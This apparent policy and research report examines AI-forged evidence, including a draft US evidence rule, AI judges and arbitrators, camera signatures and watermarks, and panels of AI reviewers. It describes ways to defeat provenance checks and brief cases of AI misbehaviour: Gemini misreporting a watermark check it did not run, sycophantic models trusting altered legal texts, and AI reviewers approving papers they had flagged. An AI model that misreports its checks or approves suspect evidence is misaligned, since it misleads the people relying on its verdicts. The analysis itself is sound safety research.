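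In September 2026, the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, set out a newer version of the draft that keeps the same two steps. Capra has also proposed listing eight kinds of supporting evidence in the note to the rule. Brinsa points out that at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The others include strange metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the item, and independent evidence that contradicts it. At least three of the eight would have applied to the Mendones videos, since their metadata was odd, the lips didn't match the words, and a genuine video contradicted them. Software could check metadata and timestamps with little effort, as long as the system that receives the file keeps the original.

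Mendones was a state case, so the federal rule would not have applied to it, but it shows two limits of the draft. The draft procedure begins with a challenge from the opposing party, whereas the judge in Mendones noticed the fakes herself. The draft also covers only generative AI. The judge concluded that two of the screenshots had been produced by AI "or, at least", materially altered, and someone could have made such alterations with an ordinary photo editor. An opponent may be able to show that an exhibit is false without knowing which tool the forger used. The committee is considering whether to cover all AI, but the rule would still not cover forgeries made without AI.

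The draft would also apply to documents that courts normally accept without a witness, such as sealed public records. Heaton and colleagues report a scenario from Erica Yew, a California judge, in which someone gives a county clerk a forged vehicle title, the clerk enters it into the official records, and the forger can then obtain a certified copy. Checking with the issuer exposes most forged documents, but in this case the clerk would wrongly confirm that the title is genuine.

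### Why the committee is waiting

The committee thinks Rule 901 doesn't need changing for now, because few courts have had to deal with possible deepfakes. It is refining the draft so that it can act quickly if that changes. The committee decided to wait partly because of a survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Of 931 judges who responded, 15 (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake.

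The survey is good evidence that such challenges were rare in federal courts, but it doesn't measure how many fakes courts admitted, since judges can't report fakes that nobody noticed. It had a 45% response rate and excluded state courts, which hear most family disputes. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

On October 15, 2026, the committee heard from a panel of specialists in Boston. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not expect that a scientific method for detecting AI images would ever exist. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both work on technical proof of origin, so they know the subject well but also have a professional interest in an alternative to detection. Their outlook for detection is a forecast, and the top commercial services in VendorBench-100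 caught most of the fakes in that test.

Brinsa, writing five days after the meeting, says Rule 901(c) is still a working draft that the committee has not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

### Genuine evidence called fake

As people learn more about deepfakes, it becomes easier to dismiss a damaging recording as fake. Lawyers call this the liar's dividend. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the plaintiff asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk talking about the safety of its driver-assistance system was authentic. Tesla refused, arguing that Musk's fame made him a target for deepfakes. Mitchell writes in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the court rebuked Tesla because any famous person could use the same excuse to disown things they really said.

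The requirement for initial evidence in Rule 901(c) is meant to prevent unsupported claims that evidence is fake. Courts already have other ways to limit such claims. Furman's report cites a case in which a court excluded a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in dispute. In another case, a lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court overturned the verdict.

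Canadian judges have similar guidance. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, they should weigh a claim of fakery against the rest of the evidence, rather than accept it just because the technology exists or dismiss it outright. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

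An AI judge needs a similar rule. A bare claim that a recording is fake should hardly change the odds that it is genuine, because anyone can easily make that claim, whether or not it is true. A model instructed to be wary of deepfakes might give the claim far too much weight.

Requiring evidence can also disadvantage honest people. Someone facing a forgery may not be able to afford an expert. Once the burden shifts, someone who has deleted the original file or replaced an old phone may struggle to prove that a recording is real. A court can partly make up for this by questioning both sides, but a documents-only procedure can't.

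### Arbitration on documents alone

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't bind arbitrators, so Rules 707 and 901(c) would not protect the parties even if they took effect.

The American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes in which the parties agree to a decision based only on documents. The software analyses the submissions and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing a decision.

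This arrangement suits disputes in which both sides accept the documents but disagree about what they mean. For example, a builder and a client may agree on the contract and the invoices but not on whether the contract covers a particular delay. The arrangement is much less suited to a dispute over a forged invoice. The opposing party can at least see the invoice and object, a protection most refund systems lack. But somebody then has to decide who is telling the truth, and more documents from the same two parties may not settle it.

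How much the human review helps depends on what the arbitrator reads and can ask for. An arbitrator who checks only whether the draft follows from the documents would approve a well-reasoned award based on a forged invoice. To expose the forgery, the arbitrator would need to notice that the invoice was in dispute and then obtain the original file, a bank record or sworn testimony. A simple safeguard would be to move any case with a serious dispute about authenticity out of the documents-only procedure.

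A party that loses an arbitration has limited means of correcting a mistake afterwards. American courts can set aside an award obtained by fraud, but the losing party normally has only three months to ask. If a forgery comes to light a year later, it may be too late to have the award set aside.

### What tests of AI judges measure

Three studies have tested AI models on legal judgment. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The model decided a simulated appeal by a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. The file contained the trial court's judgment, both sides' briefs, the relevant statute, a precedent and a statement of agreed facts.

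The experiment varied whether the precedent supported upholding or overturning the conviction, and whether the defendant regretted the war's violence or showed no remorse. His attitude was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's attitude, as law students had done in an earlier version. The federal judges were swayed by sympathy and gave less weight to precedent. Tests with other models largely confirmed the result.

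Ignoring an irrelevant detail is a strength, but it doesn't show that a model can resist a false one. The two sides agreed on the facts, so GPT-4o had no reason to doubt them. If a forged exhibit had misstated the facts, a model that applied the law faithfully would have reached the wrong result. This limitation matters because judges and arbitrators already use ordinary commercial models, as Posner and Saran note.

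*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik did satisfactorily on the 50 multiple-choice questions. None passed the written part, in which candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. The models cited provisions incorrectly and argued weakly.

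Language models also graded the answers, and their marks often differed from those of the official examiners. Newer models might well pass the exam. Passing would show that they can apply procurement law to the facts in the question, but not that they can tell whether a bidder's certificate is genuine.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing false evidence. It uses 1,127 multiple-choice questions, generated by a language model, about how European Union laws affect one another, for example when one repeals or extends another. One part of the study gave models reference texts with misleading changes, such as a different date of effect or a wider exception. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading, but they still tended to rely on the altered text over what they had learned in training. This tendency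 was stronger in larger models.

This tendency would be dangerous in a judge, although most of the seven models were small and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. The false texts were also laws, which are easier to check than exhibits such as private videos or handwritten receipts because a court can look up the official version of a law.

| Study | What the models received | What it tested | Forged exhibits? |
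|---|---|---|---|
| Posner and Saran | Agreed facts, briefs and precedent | Following precedent and ignoring sympathy | No |
| Karp and colleagues | Exam questions and a set of facts | Legal knowledge and writing a judgment | No |
| Molfetta and colleagues | Questions with altered legal texts | Resistance to misleading legal sources | No |

Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the design of *Judge AI*. They would keep the law and the briefs the same, but vary whether one important exhibit is genuine or forged and whether the opposing party accepts it or calls it fake without giving a reason. Comparing verdicts on the genuine and forged versions would show how well the model resists forgery. Comparing verdicts on the genuine exhibit with and without the accusation would measure the liar's dividend, which a test using only forged exhibits would miss.

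## Signed images, watermarks and other proof of origin

An insurer can ask for a photo's provenance, a checkable record of where it came from and how it was changed, instead of searching the photo for signs of forgery. A camera can attach a signed record to each photo it takes, which helps honest customers support their evidence. An AI image generator can also hide a watermark in each picture it makes, which helps a judge recognise the output of AI tools that add them.

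### How a camera signs a photo

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Suppose a customer photographs a broken mug with a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string that changes completely if even one pixel changes.
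2. It writes a claim that covers the hash and statements about the photo, such as which device took it and when.
3. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. It then attaches the claim, the signature and a certificate identifying the signer to the file. This package is called a manifest.
4. The insurer's software checks the signature with the matching public key, checks that the certificate is on a list of trusted ones, and computes the hash of the file it received.

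If m is the image the camera took and m′ is the image the insurer received, then:

h = H(m)

s = Sign(private key, claim covering h)

The software accepts the file if the certificate is trusted, the public key confirms s, and H(m′) = h. If the customer edits the mug's handle out of the photo, the hashes no longer match. If they crop the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed record of the edit.

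C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the identity of the signer. Trusted time stamps are supposed to let software keep checking a signature after the signer's certificate expires.

Signatures can also protect some documents, including PDFs. If a bank signed its statements, changing the account number in one would invalidate the signature. A lender that required signed statements could then verify them without calling the bank.

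### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the file and that its protected parts have not changed since. It can't establish that the scene is true, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. The camera would still sign the photo if the customer broke the mug on purpose, or generated a picture of a broken mug and photographed it on a screen.

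A forger may also be able to sign an AI-generated image so that it passes as a photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who removes the marks from an AI-generated image, signs it with a certificate stolen from a device and adds a statement that a camera captured it. If nobody has reported the theft, even a careful checker may accept the image.

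Products already on sale have had similar weaknesses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one official checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

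The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The signature remained valid because the phone had stored the location in a part of the file that the hash didn't cover. In another test, they replaced a photo's time stamp without being detected. An insurer that relied on either detail to place a car at an accident could be misled despite a valid signature.

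Genuine files can fail the check too. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for legal evidence. They add that the Pixel 10 Pro and a January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of their suggestions.

Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, also conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance. They recommend protecting the signing key in a secure enclave, which is isolated hardware. The most reliable signatures come from cloud services that generate and sign an image. This is awkward for insurers because the system is better at proving that an image came from AI than that a camera took it, and a forger would remove the record of AI origin.

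A signature can cast doubt on a genuine photo. Young and colleagues describe another attack in which someone makes a trivial edit to a real photo with an AI tool, and the tool correctly records that AI changed it. A checker that shows only an "AI-modified" label then makes the whole photo look suspect. An AI judge should therefore receive the full record, including where the edit was and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

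### When the signature is missing

Few customers own equipment that signs photos. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so, according to Young and colleagues in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). They also list the Nikon Z6 III, Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and Google's Pixel 10 phone among recent releases. They expect most files to lack verifiable provenance until adoption spreads.

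*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove a signed photo's record of origin. A claims portal that compresses photos could therefore discard an honest customer's proof unless it checked the original first.

Audits of social media show that viewers often aren't told when an image or video is AI-generated. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, of more than 200 images and videos, in which LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

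These figures don't measure how often credentials survive an upload, because a label can also be missing when the generator never attached a record, or when the platform ignored the record or read it without showing a label. For example, IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta used a different kind of metadata. No published test seems to measure how often credentials survive upload to an insurer's or marketplace's portal.

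How suspicious a missing signature is depends on how many honest customers have one. Suppose 1% of claims rest on fabricated photos and no forger can obtain a valid signature:

| Honest photos that arrive with a valid signature | Chance that an unsigned photo is fabricated |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 16.8% |

At 5%, the insurer can learn almost nothing from a missing signature. Even at 95%, about five out of six customers with unsigned photos would be honest, and many of them might just have older phones. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) similarly argues that missing metadata can be treated as suspicious only if metadata is attached to genuine content as well as synthetic content.

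### How SynthID marks a generated image

Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the image itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One neural network, the encoder, changes a finished image in ways too small for people to see. Another, the decoder, later checks for the pattern without needing the original. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can mark the output of any generator. The watermark can also carry a short message, which helps the system serve different generators and users.

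By May 2026, Google said it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with its SynthID watermark, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images that month. Meta uses a separate watermark, Content Seal.

Checking images for SynthID, Google's watermark, could catch many fakes that AI judges miss. For example, the models in the SLED-1400 test rarely detected damage photos made with Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Gowal and colleagues say that SynthID marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery, so a watermark check should find most of those photos if nobody has tried to remove the mark.

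### How well watermarks survive

Google tested SynthID-O, a version of its SynthID watermark offered to partners, on images altered in 30 ways, including compression, cropping, rotation and added noise. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* reports that SynthID-O detected 99.72% of the marked images at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The test was Google's own and covered mostly everyday changes, so it doesn't show how well the watermark resists deliberate attempts to remove it.

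Results outside the laboratory are mixed. Google's SynthID watermark survived in a hoax picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell that spread through screenshots and reposts in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But a European Broadcasting Union review (EBU, 2026) found that SynthID's detector missed a Google AI image when someone had photographed it on a screen. The review also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to identify some of the company's own images after cropping. These examples don't establish how often the detectors fail.

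Photographing an AI-generated image on a screen could therefore defeat both watermarks and camera signatures. If a signing camera takes the photo and the generator's watermark doesn't survive, the forger gets a file with a valid camera signature and no sign of AI.

University of Waterloo's *Watermarks cannot deter deepfakes* (2025) reports a more technical attack that can remove any AI image watermark without knowledge of its design. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Public detectors help judges, but forgers can also use them to check whether they have removed a watermark. Limiting how often each user can query the detector slows this process.

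Software that relays a detector's results can also fail. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot three times whether SynthID showed that AI had altered a picture the White House had posted. Gemini first said yes, then called the picture an authentic photograph without running the check, and finally said that Google's AI had not made it. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) describes another fault, which Google fixed in July. An AI judge should get each file's result directly from the detector, not from a chatbot.

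### How much a watermark result should count

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular AI tool made or edited the image, but a missing one is much weaker evidence that the image is genuine, because a forger could have used a different generator or removed the mark.

If 1,000 of 100,000 claims rest on fabricated photos, and half of those photos carry a SynthID mark, a detector with the rates Google measured would flag 499 of the fakes and about 99 of the 99,000 genuine photos. About 83% of its flags would be right, compared with 15.4% in the earlier insurance example, where the detector looked for traces of generation. But the watermark detector would miss the 500 unmarked fakes, so a photo with no detected watermark would still have about a 0.5% chance of being fabricated, down from 1% before the check.

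If just 1% of the honest customers had brightened their photos with a tool that adds the mark, the detector would correctly find it in about 987 more photos. Only about 32% of the photos it flagged would then show fabricated damage.

| Result | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid camera signature | The protected parts have not changed since a trusted key signed them | A staged scene, a photographed screen or a stolen key |
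| Signature present, but the hash doesn't match | The file changed after signing | The change may be harmless, such as compression |
| No signature | Almost nothing, while few genuine photos have one | The photo may be genuine or fabricated |
| Watermark detected | A particular AI tool made or edited the image | The damage may be real, or someone may have forged the mark |
| No watermark detected | The image is less likely to come from tools the detector covers | Another generator may have made it, or someone may have removed the mark |

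Using signatures and watermarks together helps in some cases. If a photo has lost its signed record, a watermark can lead the checker to a copy stored online. Young and colleagues would treat the result as high-confidence only if the file's hash also matched that record. Compressing the photo changes its hash, so the watermark might still show where the photo came from but could not show that it was unaltered.

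### Photos taken inside the company's own app

An insurer or marketplace doesn't have to wait for customers to buy signing cameras. Its own app can open the phone's camera and refuse photos from the gallery. When the customer takes a picture of the mug, the app sends it straight to the company's server with the time and place. It can then ask for a second photo from an angle the customer could not have known in advance. Each control stops some forgeries but not others:

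| Control | Makes harder | Doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Live photos only | Uploading a generated or edited file | Photographing a screen, or altering the phone to feed the app a false image |
| Time recorded by the server | Reusing an old photo with a false date | Breaking the mug today |
| Location check | Claiming for damage in a different place | Altering the phone to report a false location |
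| Requested second angle | Using a single generated picture | Generating several consistent views, or damaging a real item |

The server should record the arrival time, because a customer can change a phone's clock. The app should sign the location along with the image, to avoid the weakness in the Pixel 10 Pro. A second angle is useful now but may become less so, since Young and colleagues expect AI tools to get better at changing a scene from several viewpoints.

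No one seems to have published a measurement of how much in-app capture reduces fraud. An insurer could find out by randomly assigning customers to the app or to ordinary uploads, then inspecting a sample of paid claims from both groups. Fewer claims in the app group would not be enough to show that the app had stopped fraud, because some honest customers might give up. Debevoise warns insurers not to overcorrect by delaying or denying legitimate claims. Customers who have already thrown away the damaged item, or who can't use the app, would need another way to claim.

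### What the EU's AI Act requires

Laws are starting to require AI companies to mark what their tools generate. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially change the material, are exempt. The exemption might cover brightening a photo of a mug, but not adding a crack to it.

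The marking requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amendment to the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has now passed. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amendment also postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but those dates don't apply to marking.

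A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. In most cases it calls for at least two methods, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Providers should add signed metadata to formats that support it and an imperceptible watermark to the content itself. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata. Text under 200 tokens, roughly a paragraph or two, is exempt from watermarking, and a typical refund complaint could be that short.

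Article 50(4) separately requires people and organisations that use an AI system, called deployers, to disclose deepfakes. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activities. A shopper who fakes a photo for a refund may therefore fall outside this requirement, although the false claim could still be fraud. The Commission encourages platforms that only pass on other people's content to preserve its marks, but Article 50 doesn't require them to, and it doesn't require insurers to check for marks.

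Early compliance was patchy. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies covered by the new European or Californian rules. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified all the test images from its own company's generator. California's law already required large providers to offer such a tool, though the EU's deadline was not until December. Even if all these companies complied, a forger could still use a generator that adds no mark.

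California's law will also affect genuine photos. From January 2027, large online platforms must preserve standard provenance data where technically feasible and let users inspect it. For cameras, phones and recorders produced from January 2028 and sold in the state, makers must give users the option to add provenance data. If many honest customers leave that option off or keep using older phones, an unsigned photo will still be weak evidence of fraud.

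## Panels of AI judges and referral to people

An insurer that doesn't trust a single AI judge can add more judges or have a person check the verdicts. Either step helps only if the added judges or the person catch what the first judge missed.

Against the best image generators, adding models catches few extra fakes. On the hardest generator in SLED-1400, the test of real and generated damage photos, Gemini 3 Flash caught 14% of the fakes, Gemini 3 Pro 7%, GPT-5.1 1.5% and Qwen3-VL 1%. Suppose an insurer investigates a photo whenever any of the four flags it. If the models' misses were independent, the panel would catch:

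1 − (0.86 × 0.93 × 0.985 × 0.99) ≈ 22%

If the other three models caught only fakes that Gemini 3 Flash also caught, the panel would catch 14% of the fakes. Most would pass even if the models caught different ones. A majority vote would catch at most 2.5%, because at least three of the four models would have to flag a photo. At least one of those three would have to be GPT-5.1 or Qwen3-VL, which together caught no more than 2.5% of the fakes.

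### How often models make the same mistake

The value of a second judge depends on how often it is wrong and on how far its errors coincide with the first judge's. For two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same cases.

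In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when picking the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges with error rates of 8% would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, and in about 4.8% if the correlation were 0.56. The second judge would then catch about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% if it were independent.

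For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ̄, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information:

effective judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ̄]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one statement followed from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A panel of similar models of any size would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

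Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. In two other tests, the best member scored 6.5 and 2.5 points higher than the panel. But an insurer would need cases with known outcomes to identify the best judge. Kohli also treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

By the same formula, the four SLED-1400 models were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.3 independent judges, partly because they all did poorly on output from the same generators.

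### Mixing models, and one AI approving another

Using judges from different companies doesn't reliably stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the activations it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each judge's own error rate also mattered, and individual pairs differed by far more than the effect of family.

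In the study by Hossain and colleagues, adding five weaker, small open models to six leading ones made errors more independent and raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, though, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another, the mixed panel was ahead, 71.3% to 68.0%. Weak judges may add votes that are independent but often wrong.

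Shared mistakes matter most when one model approves another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some of that gap may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

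In the same study, judge models overrated models that were less accurate than themselves. When both shared a misconception, the judge marked the wrong answer as right. The overrating was strongest for models from the judge's own company or with the same architecture. Shared training data could explain this, because two models that learned the same false statement can't correct each other. However, none of these studies isolates that cause.

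A company can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. It can ask two judges, separately, whether the mug broke before delivery and whether it broke after delivery. If both judges accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues found, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. This test showed, without labels, that at least 11% were false. But two judges that consistently accept a forged photo as real will pass the test.

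These studies of language models used ordinary questions and answers, not forged evidence. A forgery can lead even differently trained judges to make the same error, because they all see the same false evidence. Averaging more verdicts won't remove that error, as with the fabricated research papers in BadScientist.

### When several detectors do help

Specialised image detectors can make more varied mistakes. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran four detectors and a check for OpenAI's SynthID watermark on 200 images from GPT-Image-2 and 200 genuine photos. The last column applies the results to claims of which 1% rest on fakes:

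| Flags required | Fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.0% | 28.0% | 3% |
| Two | 91.5% | 2.0% | 32% |
| Three | 69.0% | 0 of 200 | Probably at least 28% |

Requiring a second flag removed most false alarms because the detectors wrongly flagged mostly different photos. Two detectors produced all the false alarms, one with 38 and the other with 22. They both wrongly flagged only four of the same photos, about as many as expected by chance.

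The test was easier than the work most claims departments face. The genuine photos were uploaded to Flickr from 2004 to 2014, while the fakes came from X in 2026, so the detectors may have responded partly to the photos' age or source. One detector, from the company Hive, could already identify GPT-Image-2 as an image's source, and it caught 84% of the fakes on its own with no false alarms. In a larger test of the three open detectors alone, the two-flag rule caught 69.5% of fakes and flagged 1.7% of genuine photos.

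### What a human reviewer adds

People and models made different mistakes on SLED-1400. The majority of people were right on 18.8% of images that the majority of models got wrong, and the models were right on 10.4% that people got wrong, as Tan and colleagues report. Lay participants caught 48.5% of the fakes from the hardest generator. If their misses were independent of Gemini 3 Flash's, a process that acted on a flag from either would catch:

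1 − (0.515 × 0.86) ≈ 56%

It would also keep all of the reviewer's false alarms, which affected 35.8% of genuine photos. Other ways of combining the two give different results:

| Who must flag the photo | Fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 14% | 0% |
| Reviewer alone | 48.5% | 35.8% |
| Reviewer or model | 56% | 35.8% |
| Reviewer and model | 7% | 0% |
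| Reviewer and model judge separately, and a second reviewer breaks ties | 31% | 13% |

Among 1,000 claims with 20 such fakes, acting on either flag would catch 11 fakes and accuse 351 honest customers. The tie-breaking procedure would catch 6 and accuse 126. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which is optimistic, especially for two people who may both distrust creased receipts.

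The best combination also depends on the evidence. In *Is this real?*, software did better than people on fake images, but people did better on fake videos. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people were less accurate on images that had been sent over the internet or re-digitised. Most participants also said they leaned toward calling an image AI-generated when they couldn't decide, so a reviewer might wrongly reject an honest customer's blurry photo.

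### Whether reviewers correct the AI or defer to it

The calculations assume that the reviewer judges the photo without knowing the model's verdict. Seeing the verdict first can change the reviewer's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

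Training in AI use doesn't prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases, and that group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the drop on them was about 28 points.

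Reviewers can also reject an AI verdict that is right. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and surgery, with a fictitious AI model's verdict on whether each was a lie. People departed further from verdicts with higher stated confidence, particularly verdicts of deception. Their changes reduced accuracy or left it the same. The researchers suggest people overrate their ability to detect lies and find it socially risky to call someone a liar.

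Ease of checking may explain part of the difference. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that checked debt collection files against legal requirements and made its recommendations easy to verify by linking each one to quotes or tables in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some.

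A link to the file wouldn't expose a forged bank statement, because the forged file would contain the quoted line. A claims handler who can't check a photo may therefore accept a model's "no signs of manipulation" too readily, but may also be reluctant to act when the model correctly identifies a fake. Both tendencies would help a forger.

One remedy is to collect the two judgements separately, as in the last row of the table above. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this procedure with existing human and AI decisions from ten datasets, including one on deepfakes. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who received correct AI advice that contradicted their own view adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

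The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It did 10.4 points better than the advice method when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong, so it does better overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. Most claims are probably honest, so a cautious model would usually be right more often than that, but the cases where the procedure did worse would be the forgeries.

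### Rules that tie doubt to the outcome

A warning achieves little if the reviewer ignores it when deciding, as AI reviewers in BadScientist did when they gave acceptable scores to papers they had flagged. People have a related weakness. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression continued to influence participants even when they had been warned it was fake.

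The simplest fix is to block approval of a flagged item until someone has reviewed it a second time. In the earlier insurance example, that means 5,850 second reviews per 100,000 claims, mostly of honest claims. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that the second reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the flag. Even so, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that merely having a human overseer can create an illusion of control, so the company should measure how often the second review changes a wrong decision.

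High-value claims justify evidence from outside the submission, such as a bank record or an inspection. If an outside check always exposes a fake, it pays for itself when:

claim value × probability of fabrication > cost of the check

When a claim has a 1% chance of being fabricated, a £10 check is worthwhile if the claim is for more than £1,000. Once a detector's flag has raised that chance to 15.4%, the check is worthwhile above about £65. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports a test of payment approvals in which a rule requiring agreement across two separate sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at equal safety.

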